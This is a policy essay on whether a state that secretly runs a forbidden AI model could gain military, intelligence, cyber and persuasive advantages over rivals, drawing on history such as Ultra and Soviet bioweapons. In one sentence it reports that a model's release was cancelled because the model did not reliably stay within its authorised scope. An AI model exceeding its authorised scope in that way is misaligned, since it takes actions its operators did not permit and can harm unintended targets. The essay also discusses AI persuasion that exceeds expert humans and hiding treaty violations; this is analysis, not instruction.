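Defenders can make up for some of the difference by searching more. The software developer Drew Breunig, whom Willison (2026) quotes, concluded from AISI's results that securing a system means spending more tokens on finding exploits than attackers will spend on using them. Suppose a permitted model finds a particular flaw in one search out of 1,000. After 2,000 independent searches, the chance that it has found the flaw is

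1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%

A program with 50 such flaws would have about seven left, and an attacker may need only one. In practice, more would remain, because copies of the same model tend to miss the same flaws.

Epoch's distinction between finding and exploiting flaws is encouraging for defenders, who need to find and repair flaws but don't have to write reliable exploits. Mythos Preview had its clearest lead in writing those exploits. An agreement could therefore permit models that are good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, if developers can separate the two skills. But Epoch thinks Mythos Preview raised few false alarms partly because it could prove a flaw was real by exploiting it. People would have to check more of the findings from a model that couldn't do this, and Glasswing already had too few people to do that.

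Defenders have other advantages. They can read private source code, and one repair by the software's maker protects every customer who installs it. They can also separate their most important systems from the internet, record network activity and limit what each user may do. These measures protect against undiscovered flaws, and work best if a government adopts them before it learns of a hidden model.

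### Whether cyber power can decide a conflict

Many scholars doubt that cyberattacks can win conflicts on their own. The political scientist Erik Gartzke made the best-known case in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). He argued that the damage is usually temporary, so an attack gives the attacker little lasting power unless military force follows while the victim is still recovering. Cyber weapons also make poor threats, because an attacker that proves it can get into a system helps the victim shut it out. Gartzke expected cyberattacks to help mostly states that were already strong in conventional weapons.

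In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer explained why cyber operations tend to disappoint even when the hackers are skilled. An attacker wants speed, strong effects and control, but improving one usually makes the others worse. Studying Russian operations against Ukraine, he found that attackers needed long preparation to cause physical effects and lost control when their operations moved fast and spread widely. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did enormous damage in Ukraine, then spread around the world and hit Russian companies.

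Models like Mythos Preview weaken some of these arguments. Speed depends largely on skilled labour, and in some attempts the model completed work that would take an expert 20 hours. It can also work on thousands of networks at once, which no human team can. A state that kept finding new flaws might attack again as fast as the victim recovered, so damage to the country as a whole could continue even if it was temporary in each place.

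The evidence on control is much less favourable to the attacker. AISI's simulations didn't measure whether the model could stay unnoticed, and OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. An agent like that might alert the victim early or damage a hospital network its government meant to leave alone. Physical sabotage still requires knowledge of the particular plant, some of which isn't in any software the state can download.

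A faster model also does not remove the problem of making threats. A government that uses its secret access to a rival's networks to demand concessions reveals that access. The rival can then disconnect networks, restore systems from backups, or threaten to retaliate by other means, including nuclear ones. Disconnecting harms a modern economy, which depends on its networks, but leaves the rival's army in place.

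A secret cyber model could most plausibly become decisive by leaving a rival unable to respond, either by disabling its nuclear command systems or by blinding its army just as an invasion began. About an hour before its troops crossed the border in February 2022, Russia tried something like the second when it knocked out the Viasat satellite network that Ukraine's forces used. Ukraine fought on despite the disruption to its communications. A very capable model might have helped Russia reach more of the army's systems, but no public test shows that a model could disable a whole military at a chosen moment.

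The state could also attack the rival's AI programme. In Gan's main case, the weaker country cheats throughout a 36-month pause, and the leader still wins after restarting because its research is much faster. Gan's equations imply that the weaker country would reach the top level around month 48 if nobody overtook it. To get there first, it would have to delay the leader's restart by about ten months. Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours after the 2015 cyberattack on their grid. Damaged cooling or electrical equipment could take months to replace, but the weaker country would have to hit most of the leader's large data centres, keep them from recovering, and avoid provoking an attack on its own data centres.

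## Weapons design, intelligence and influence

Building and testing a new missile or submarine detector takes up most of the time between the idea and a usable weapon. A hidden model could therefore transform a state's weapons laboratories years before its armed forces had new equipment. It could help sooner with work that needs no hardware, such as cyber exploits, intelligence assessments and plans of attack, which are ready to use as soon as they are finished.

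### From an idea to a trained unit

| Step | What a hidden model could shorten | What other states might see |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Searching the literature, proposing mechanisms, ruling out dead ends | Almost nothing |
| Design | Simulations, drawings, control software, paperwork | Almost nothing, unless staff or files leak |
| Test | Choosing fewer and better tests, analysing the results | Launches, explosions, sea trials |
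| Production | Planning the factory and programming its machines | Construction, purchases of materials and machine tools |
| Fielding | Schedules for supply and maintenance | New bases, vehicles, ships or satellites |
| Training | Simulators and manuals | Exercises and radio traffic |

The steps a model shortens most are the hardest to see from outside. Suppose a weapon normally takes ten years: three for the idea and design, three for testing, and four for everything else. If the model makes the idea and design stage ten times as fast and halves the testing time, the weapon still takes 5.8 years. For most of that time, foreign intelligence services can look for signs of the work.

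A rival would see the new weapon but not any model that helped design it. Good engineers can design a good missile without AI, so a test launch or a new factory is no evidence that a state has broken an agreement on AI. The rival would at least know that it needed a defence against the missile.

The case for expecting much larger gains is that AI could speed up science. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on its first deployment. They also warn that discoveries made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible to observe from outside. The tenfold rate is an illustration, and they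 say there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science. The sensors in use would also advance less than the science, because people would still have to test the instruments at sea and build enough of them.

Armed forces can also waste a technology they already have. Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that the history of military innovation suggests adopting a technology matters more than being first to the breakthrough. The testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, was based on work at RAND. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy interviewed by Pruet and colleagues, compared armed forces that can't absorb AI to someone sitting at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

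### Whether anyone would notice the factories

The participant in the Plan A discussion who wanted to dismantle the chip factories expected a covert project to be detected when it started building robots and weapons, unless it had a superintelligence that could make invincible tiny machines in a basement. This is a good argument about weapons needed in large numbers. A state can't replace its army with robots, for example, without mines, power stations and assembly plants. The argument is weaker if the world already has many robots and drones, because a military build-up then looks much like ordinary growth. It is also weaker for some weapons that need hardly any new industry.

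A secret model could help a state write better software for weapons it already owns. A state with 10,000 drones could install new guidance software on all of them, and satellite images would not show the change. The drones might become much more effective, but their range and explosive charge would stay the same.

Another kind of weapon is small and used by surprise. In June 2025 Ukraine hit strategic bombers at several Russian airfields with more than a hundred small drones that it had smuggled deep into the country in trucks. Russia didn't stop the preparations, which took about a year and a half. A hidden model could help plan many such attacks, and there would be no factory for other states to see. But Russia still had its missile silos, mobile launchers and submarines after the attack, and the war went on. The participant's argument therefore holds up fairly well for conquest but badly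 for a damaging surprise.

### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are the usual example of a weapon that could kill very many people without a large industrial base. The best public experiment on how much AI helps with the laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus. About half could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

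Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The range is consistent with models moderately reducing the chance of success or substantially increasing it. People with models did get further, reaching 21 of 22 intermediate steps more often than people without them. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

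The trial is good evidence that an individual amateur with a mid-2025 chatbot would probably have failed, but it is weak evidence about a state's experts and sets no upper limit on what a government laboratory could do. The novices had to learn to handle equipment and keep samples clean, which is hard to learn from text and which professional biologists already know. The models also often recommended the wrong materials, a mistake that an expert is more likely to catch. But experts have less use for basic instructions, so a model would have to help them with problems that nobody in the laboratory could solve, and the trial didn't test that. A state could also assign a large team, pay for years of failed attempts and use a much newer model.

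The Soviet biological weapons programme shows what a large secret programme was worth to the state that ran it. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons, and then expanded its secret work. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a breach but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

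The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for most of two decades, in violation of a treaty that provided no inspections. It is much harder to identify what it gained. A weapon that rivals don't know about can't deter or frighten them, and there is no good evidence that the Soviet Union ever used these weapons in war. Their main role would probably have been in a war with the West, when both sides also had thousands of nuclear warheads. The programme might have mattered in such a war, so it seems useless partly because, by luck, that war never happened.

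A state can use a secret model every day in peacetime, unlike a stockpile of anthrax. But if the state mainly uses the model to develop another secret weapon, that weapon may be as useless as the anthrax until a war begins.

### Finding every submarine and launcher

A state with superior weapons still can't impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival that has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of the rival's nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return. A commentary from LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, concludes that if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race won't "rule the world". If AI undermines deterrence, states will take great risks to protect their ability to retaliate.

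In the *Foreign Affairs* article "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, argued that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advanced AI. They explained their argument at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours. To avoid retaliation, an attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links between the rival's leaders and their forces, or shoot down whatever the rival launched in reply.

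Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies listen for them, but this is getting harder as submarines become quieter and the oceans noisier. Nuclear submarines have collided underwater because neither crew detected the other. A model might help locate submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that no human analyst could connect. But covering the oceans would take a vast number of sensors and underwater drones, including some in waters where the rival can sabotage them.

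Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, are more vulnerable. Winter-Levy described searching for them as a proven application of AI, because the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Even a rough location would help an attacker that planned to destroy the whole area with nuclear weapons.

The attacker must find every target. If it tracks each of the n targets independently with probability p, its chance of knowing where all of them are at the moment of attack is pⁿ.

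| Chance of tracking each target | Finds all of 10 | Finds all of 100 | Average number missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | less than 0.01% | 10 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

A hidden model that raised the tracking rate from 90% to 99% would be a major advance, but an attacker targeting 100 launchers would still probably miss at least one. A single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Errors also aren't independent in practice. If the rival found one way to fool the model, such as a convincing decoy, it could use that method everywhere, and the attacker might discover only after the attack that it had missed dozens of targets.

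A rival doesn't need equally good AI to hide its launchers and submarines. Lalwani and Winter-Levy suggest hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers, driving faster, and playing recordings of submarines underwater. AI can also help with deception. RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks it may act as a "fog of war machine" that lets deterrence hold, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

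Mitre's example of a "wonder weapon" is a first cyber strike so complete that the victim can't strike back with cyberattacks of its own. Nuclear forces are better protected against an attempt to prevent retaliation by disabling their command system. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real network, since an attempt might look like the start of a nuclear war. A cyberattack could still delay the response long enough to matter in combination with other attacks.

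Both Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect governments to adapt, and a hidden model challenges this part of their argument most. In the interview, Winter-Levy distinguished between covering the ocean with sensors, which rivals would see, and getting better at interpreting data the state already collects, which they might not. A hidden model could provide the second kind of improvement, and a rival could count every American satellite without knowing how well American analysts understood the images.

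Something like this happened in the Cold War. According to work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green that Winter-Levy cites, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s than most people realise, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter. The United States held this largely hidden advantage for years, but it was never large enough for a disarming strike.

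A hidden model might open a wider gap, and the rival's best protection is to take the easy precautions anyway. Even with a wider gap, someone has to act on the model's answer. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe it if told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Acting on it would mean launching hundreds of warheads based on a claim that nobody could test.

Experts disagree about whether a first strike must destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons to be useful. Many academics hold that if 10% of Russia's weapons got through, the result would be a catastrophe for the United States, and having destroyed the other 90% would hardly matter. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If a government holds this second view, a hidden model could change its behaviour well before the tracking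 rate approached 100%. The government might make bolder threats in a crisis because it expected to suffer less, and a rival unaware of the model could misread those threats as bluffs.

### Cheap interceptors and satellites

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed opposing case. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading state could then afford dense constellations of radar and laser satellites to find submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of orbital interceptors to stop any surviving missiles.

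Much depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other pays to counter it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defence loses the spending race. It would win if interceptors cost $100,000, but that would take a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and a defender usually needs more than one interceptor per missile, plus some for decoys.

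In his accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales take another 21–22%. If AI did all of this work at no cost, the companies' costs would fall by only a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, which include welding, assembly and purchased parts, by roughly 70–80%. Pimpale replies in effect that design and testing also make the parts expensive. A device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost over $100,000, although its materials may cost a few thousand. Large savings are therefore plausible, but he doesn't show that they add up to a factor of ten.

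Current estimates for missile defence give some sense of how far costs would have to fall. Winter-Levy put one American proposal at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, for a system that might block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. At a tenth of the price, the system would still cost $350 billion and would not stop Russia's missiles. A defence that stopped 99% of the warheads from a single fully loaded submarine would let two through.

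Pimpale's argument applies to any wide lead in AI, hidden or not, and the megaprojects he describes would be among the most conspicuous things a state could build. A rival would have years to add missiles or attack the AI programme behind the build-up. But it would first have to find that programme, and Pimpale thinks interference works only before the lead grows too large. A state might also build the satellites openly for an innocent reason. The United States already plans a radar constellation, with a first launch in 2028, and an orbital missile defence called Golden Dome. A hidden model could make such systems much more capable than they appear.

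No public evidence so far suggests that a model could remove a major power's ability to retaliate, and the physical obstacles are severe. A hidden model seems considerably more likely to give its owner a better idea of where some of the rival's forces are.

### Reading what the state already collects

A hidden model is also well suited to intelligence analysis outside nuclear targeting, because the agencies already have the data, the analysis never has to leave the building, and the people under observation notice nothing. Computing capacity would be ample, since 100,000 hidden H100s could generate about 1.6 trillion words a day at the rate in the earlier worked example. That is far more than any minister could read, so the agency would need the model mostly to filter out material.

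Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could work out secrets without stealing them. They separate social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, such as a trick in weapons physics. A model might approximate the cabinet's discussion from the ministers' past behaviour and public movements. It might find the physics trick by reasoning from published science, as another scientist could.

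Technological secrets are the more convincing case. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but academics in the United States discovered it independently within a few years. The example also shows a limit to a hidden model's value, because others may discover whatever the state discovers by reasoning. That may take them longer if the agreement restricts them to weaker models.

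A model's guesses about people are harder to check than its technical proposals. A laboratory can test a proposed alloy, but an agency that reads a model's reconstruction of a cabinet meeting may never learn whether it was right. Testing the model on past cases would help if the agency had good records of what happened. Without such tests, officials might trust a reconstruction too much because it is fluent.

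### Planning wars and negotiations

Better information is most useful if the state can plan further ahead than its rival. Pruet and colleagues define a planner's effective planning horizon as the number of successive decisions whose consequences it can reliably evaluate. Some moves look attractive until a late step, as when an army advances quickly along a road that can't carry its supplies. If only one side can foresee that step, it can set traps the other won't recognise. Pruet and colleagues expect such advantages to appear in jumps, when a model can first plan far enough ahead to foresee the step a given trap depends on.

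Simple arithmetic supports part of this. A model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time gets a whole 20-step sequence right 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%, so a modest improvement per step makes much longer plans usable. But wars are less predictable than this calculation assumes, because an opponent changes its behaviour, hides its forces and sometimes makes foolish decisions that no planner expected. Pruet and colleagues offer the idea as an open technical question and present no test of a model planning a real campaign.

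In a negotiation, the most valuable thing to know is usually the least the other side will accept. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, American codebreakers read Japan's instructions to its delegates. The delegates were asking for 70% of the American battleship tonnage, but the cables showed that Japan would settle for 60%. The Americans held out for 60% and got it. The American total was 525,000 tons, so the difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

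A hidden model could help a state routinely work out which terms a rival would accept, in trade and border talks as well as arms control, and the gains might add up over many years. But knowing a rival's limits precisely doesn't change them, so the state would gain only what the rival was willing to concede. On issues such as territory or the survival of its government, a nuclear-armed state may simply refuse. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic strength but can't make it do much that it doesn't want to do.

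### Persuading foreigners

A state might gain influence abroad through persuasion, if its model could change what a foreign public wanted. The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AISI and several universities. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

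The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

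The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also largely unable to tell which persuaders were giving them false information, which would help a government willing to lie.

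The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to an AI or to a fundraiser whose firm had worked for Save the Children, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21 pence relative to the control group, and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions later disappeared. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later. A state could time its campaign for the week before a vote. It could also keep the conversations going for months, but nobody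 has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

A violating state may not need its hidden model for persuasion. The AI persuaders were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and if they won by supplying more claims, a more capable model might not do much better. Persuasion also takes little compute. Six replies of 294 words come to about 2,400 tokens, so the 100,000 H100s in the worked example could write the AI's side of ten million such conversations in about 16 minutes.

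Getting ten million foreigners to talk to the model is much harder. The study participants were paid volunteers, but voters can ignore a stranger's message and platforms can block the accounts that send it. A covert campaign would also give investigators millions of messages to examine, though they would have trouble telling whether a forbidden or a permitted model wrote them.

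## What secrecy gains and costs the state

A hidden model suits some purposes much better than others. An agency can read a rival's cables only as long as the rival doesn't know, but a government that wants to frighten the rival into a concession has to show the rival some of what it can do. Keeping the model hidden also costs the state money and deprives it of users and outside scrutiny.

### What rivals can't copy, repair or answer

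A company that sells access to a model gives competitors a way to copy the model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model (the teacher) and trains a weaker model (the student) on the answers, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, relays Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts to send Claude millions of requests in order to distill it. Elbaum, a computer scientist, thinks distillation probably explains a significant part of China's recent progress, but accepts that its share would be hard to measure. To show how cheap distillation can be, he cites a 2023 Stanford model that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. But the Stanford team started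 with a finished Llama model and used answers from an OpenAI model to teach it to follow instructions, so the $600 didn't pay for most of the resulting model's knowledge. Distillation helps most when the copier is already fairly close behind.

If a state never lets outsiders use its model, rivals can't distil it. They might capture one of its exploits or photograph a weapon it helped design, but they won't get the millions of answers needed for distillation. As a rough estimate from Gan's simplified formula, a follower that closes a six-month lead in 12 months with the help of the leader's ideas would need 30 months with only its own research. The formula covers the spread of research ideas in general, so distillation would account for only part of the difference.

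Secrecy also leaves rivals without a specific threat to defend against. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working altogether if an adversary learns of them. For example, an enemy that learns of a method for disabling its missiles through a software flaw can repair the flaw. By this definition, a hidden model is only partly clandestine. It keeps working after a rival discovers it, but the rival can often repair the flaws the model has found or replace the codes it has broken.

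The most valuable gain may be that rivals see no reason to respond, but this depends heavily on whether they have agreed to stop. AI Futures Project founder Daniel Kokotajlo used to think that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. In the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explains that he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. If he is right, secrecy doesn't slow anyone down in an open race. Under an agreement, rivals have stopped, and news of a violation could start them again. In Gan's main case, the leader stands still for 36 months only because it believes the follower is doing the same.

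### A threat nobody has heard of

If a state says nothing about a secret capability, it can't use it to deter or threaten. If it claims to have the capability but offers no proof, the rival may not believe it. If it offers proof, the rival may find a countermeasure. Green and Long introduce this problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. An American general attacks before the Soviet leaders have told anyone about the machine, so it deters nobody.

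Secrecy can even make war more likely. In the 2021 International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Austin Long explained that two states hiding their real strength from each other may both be too optimistic about how a war would go. A rival that knew about the hidden model might avoid a war it would otherwise start.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argued that revealing secret capabilities can benefit a state in a long peacetime competition, though most scholars had thought states had little reason to do so. Whether it does depends on whether the state has another way to do the same job (uniqueness) and how well the adversary could respond. The risk is lowest when the state can replace the capability and the adversary can't easily counter it, and highest when the capability is irreplaceable and the adversary could counter it within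 a week.

Their main example is the American tracking of Soviet submarines that Winter-Levy also cited. In the 1960s American officials kept it secret because it gave them warning of a major war that they could hardly get in any other way, and because they expected the Soviets to find a countermeasure if they knew. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, then revealed it to the Soviets, who built longer-range missiles that let their submarines patrol in protected waters near home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of their ability to track the submarines, and doubted that the Soviets could build truly quiet ones even if they knew a lot about how the tracking worked. Senior naval officers therefore discussed it much more openly, including before Congress. According to International Security, a former policymaker said they had wanted to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

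The table applies the two criteria to things a hidden model might produce. The response times are rough guesses.

| What the model produces | Can the state replace it? | How fast could the rival respond? | What the criteria favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exploit among thousands | Yes | Days or weeks | Unclear |
| A method of breaking the rival's codes | Probably not | Months, for its most important messages | Concealing |
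| A way to find submarines in existing data | Probably not | Years | Unclear |
| Better guidance for existing missiles | Yes, by building more missiles | Years | Revealing |

Like the codebreaking method, the model itself is better kept secret. It is the source of everything in the table, and a rival that learns of it could attack the data centre as well as restart its own research. A state that broke the agreement has another reason for secrecy, which Green and Long's two criteria don't cover, because revealing the model would mean admitting the violation.

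To coerce a rival, the state has to disclose only the weapon, not the model that helped design it. Holmes (2020) suggests in *Article Review 145* that a state can reveal a capability while hiding the technical details. The United States seems to have done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. According to Green and Long, the Soviets learned that stealth worked, while American intelligence allegedly fed them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. The state could similarly test a remarkable missile in public and credit its engineers.

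The state also has to consider when to reveal what it can do. Long expects a state in an all-out war to use whatever it has. Revealing a capability in order to end a crisis achieves less, because the adversary may back down, repair its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later. A state that used its model's products this way would need a concession that is hard to reverse, such as territory or the destruction of the rival's weapons.

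### How the Allies hid Ultra

A state can give away a secret by acting on it. The Allies faced this problem in the Second World War with Ultra, the intelligence they got from breaking high-level enemy ciphers, including Germany's Enigma. If a British submarine had met every supply ship bound for North Africa, the Germans would have suspected that their ciphers were broken.

If ordinary reconnaissance finds one convoy in four, the chance of finding all of ten convoys by luck is about one in a million. The chance of finding at least five of them is about 8%, which might not alarm anyone. An attacker with perfect information could therefore let half the convoys go or make its success look less surprising.

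The Allies put a lot of effort into the second option. They sent aircraft to fly over convoys they had already located, so that the ships' crews would think the aircraft had found them. They also sent two or three extra search missions to other areas, so that their own airmen wouldn't wonder why one flight always found the ships. The Axis came to suspect that there were about 400 Allied submarines in the Mediterranean, when there were 25. Once, five ships left Naples with essential supplies and there was no time to stage a sighting. Churchill approved the attack anyway, and afterwards the Allies radioed congratulations to an imaginary spy in Naples. By some accounts, the Germans decrypted the message and believed it.

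According to a well-known story, Churchill let the Luftwaffe bomb Coventry in November 1940 to protect Ultra. Several people who worked in wartime intelligence have refuted it. The decrypts indicated that a large raid was coming but didn't identify the target.

Despite these precautions, the Germans grew suspicious. After a British destroyer appeared at a tiny Caribbean island where three U-boats had just met, Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered a review of Enigma's security. The reviewers concluded that Enigma wasn't the cause, but Dönitz changed the settings anyway, and the codebreakers lost access for a time. A new version of the machine later shut them out of Atlantic U-boat messages from February to December 1942.

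Hiding the source also made the intelligence less persuasive. Britain warned Stalin about the German invasion in 1941 without saying how it knew, and he refused to believe the warning. Arthur Harris, the head of RAF Bomber Command, didn't have clearance for Ultra. According to one historian, he resisted orders to bomb oil plants partly because he didn't know that his superiors were using intercepted German messages to measure the damage. Ultra was still useful until the end of the war, and historians estimate that it shortened the war by between three months and four years.

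A state with a hidden model could credit its discoveries to a permitted model, an excuse the Allies lacked when they were hiding that they had broken Enigma. The excuse becomes less believable as the gap between the two models grows. The state would also face more suspicion than the Allies did, because the Germans thought breaking Enigma would take too much effort to be practical, whereas the parties to an AI agreement would look for signs of cheating from the start. A state about to strike a decisive blow no longer needs an excuse, because it no longer needs to keep the model secret.

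### Revenue and feedback

A secret model earns no money, even though the market for such models is large. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). A month later, Axios reported that annual recurring revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

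A covert project would have far fewer chips than these companies, so it would give up much less revenue. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example produce 25 million tokens per second. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, they would earn about $7.9 billion a year if customers bought every token, and perhaps a third of that in practice. For comparison, the US government requested about $100 billion for its intelligence programmes in 2025. The loss would matter more to a smaller country, but a great power could easily afford it.

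Even this overstates the loss, because the violating state can't lawfully sell the forbidden model anyway. It gives up only the revenue it could have earned by running permitted models on the hidden chips. Its companies can still sell permitted models from their declared data centres.

The state also loses feedback from customers. Customers give a model far stranger tasks than its developers would think of, and their complaints show where it fails. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post about whether companies could hide very rapid AI progress, lists the need for customer interactions as one objection to secret development. Kokotajlo agrees that a model would be hard to hide if it had to learn from millions of customers, but doesn't expect this to be necessary in the next few years. Computers can check many of the answers in mathematics and programming. For other work, the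 state could study how people use its permitted models and ask its officials to test the hidden one. The state would lack experience mainly with tasks that few officials do and that permitted models can't yet attempt.

### Whether power comes from wide use

Limiting a model to a few agencies may also greatly reduce what it adds to national power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case for this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that widely adopting general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, matters more than dominating the newest industries, which many accounts of how great powers rise focus on. General-purpose technologies can improve work in almost every industry, but they take decades to spread, and the country that trains enough ordinary engineers to put them to use gains the most.

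In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to how widely American manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry, but it did not overtake the United States, although many Americans had expected it to. Ding argues that computers spread more widely through the American economy.

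If a hidden model doubles the output of 50,000 officials and scientists, the state gains the equivalent of 50,000 workers. If a publicly available model makes 100 million people 5% more productive, the country gains the equivalent of five million. This comparison treats all work as equally valuable. Some work, such as codebreaking, may be worth more to the state, but the work added by the hidden model would have to be 100 times as valuable on average to make up the difference.

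In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish advances in AI methods from the development of useful products and their adoption. They expect product development and adoption to take decades because people and organisations change slowly. Factory owners, for example, needed about 40 years to get the main benefits of electricity because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that developers have to learn much of what makes a system reliable by gradually using it in the real world. The developers of a secret model could learn this only from its use inside state agencies.

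Secrecy slows adoption even within government. The United States limits who may know about its most sensitive military projects through special access programmes. Green and Long report that participants in classified war games often have to trust that a secret capability exists and will work, without learning anything about it. Commanders who first hear about a hidden model's abilities during a crisis won't have made plans that use them. Holmes adds that a weapon may perform badly if its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions. Soldiers might have to act on the model's advice without ever having seen it, even if the agencies with access practised with it every day.

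The usual reply is that an AI able to do research doesn't need wide adoption. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* expects companies with such an AI to use it mainly to speed up their own research and to care less about selling their best models to millions of people. One laboratory could then get most of the benefit. This depends on research gains compounding on a fixed stock of chips, which is uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect the resulting models to need real-world trials before anyone could rely on them for important work.

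Both arguments can be right about different kinds of power. Ding explains how countries become richer than their rivals over decades. A state that wants to break codes or find submarines needs only a few thousand skilled users, and wants results while the agreement still restrains its rivals. Adoption matters if the state wants to re-equip an army or overtake a larger economy.

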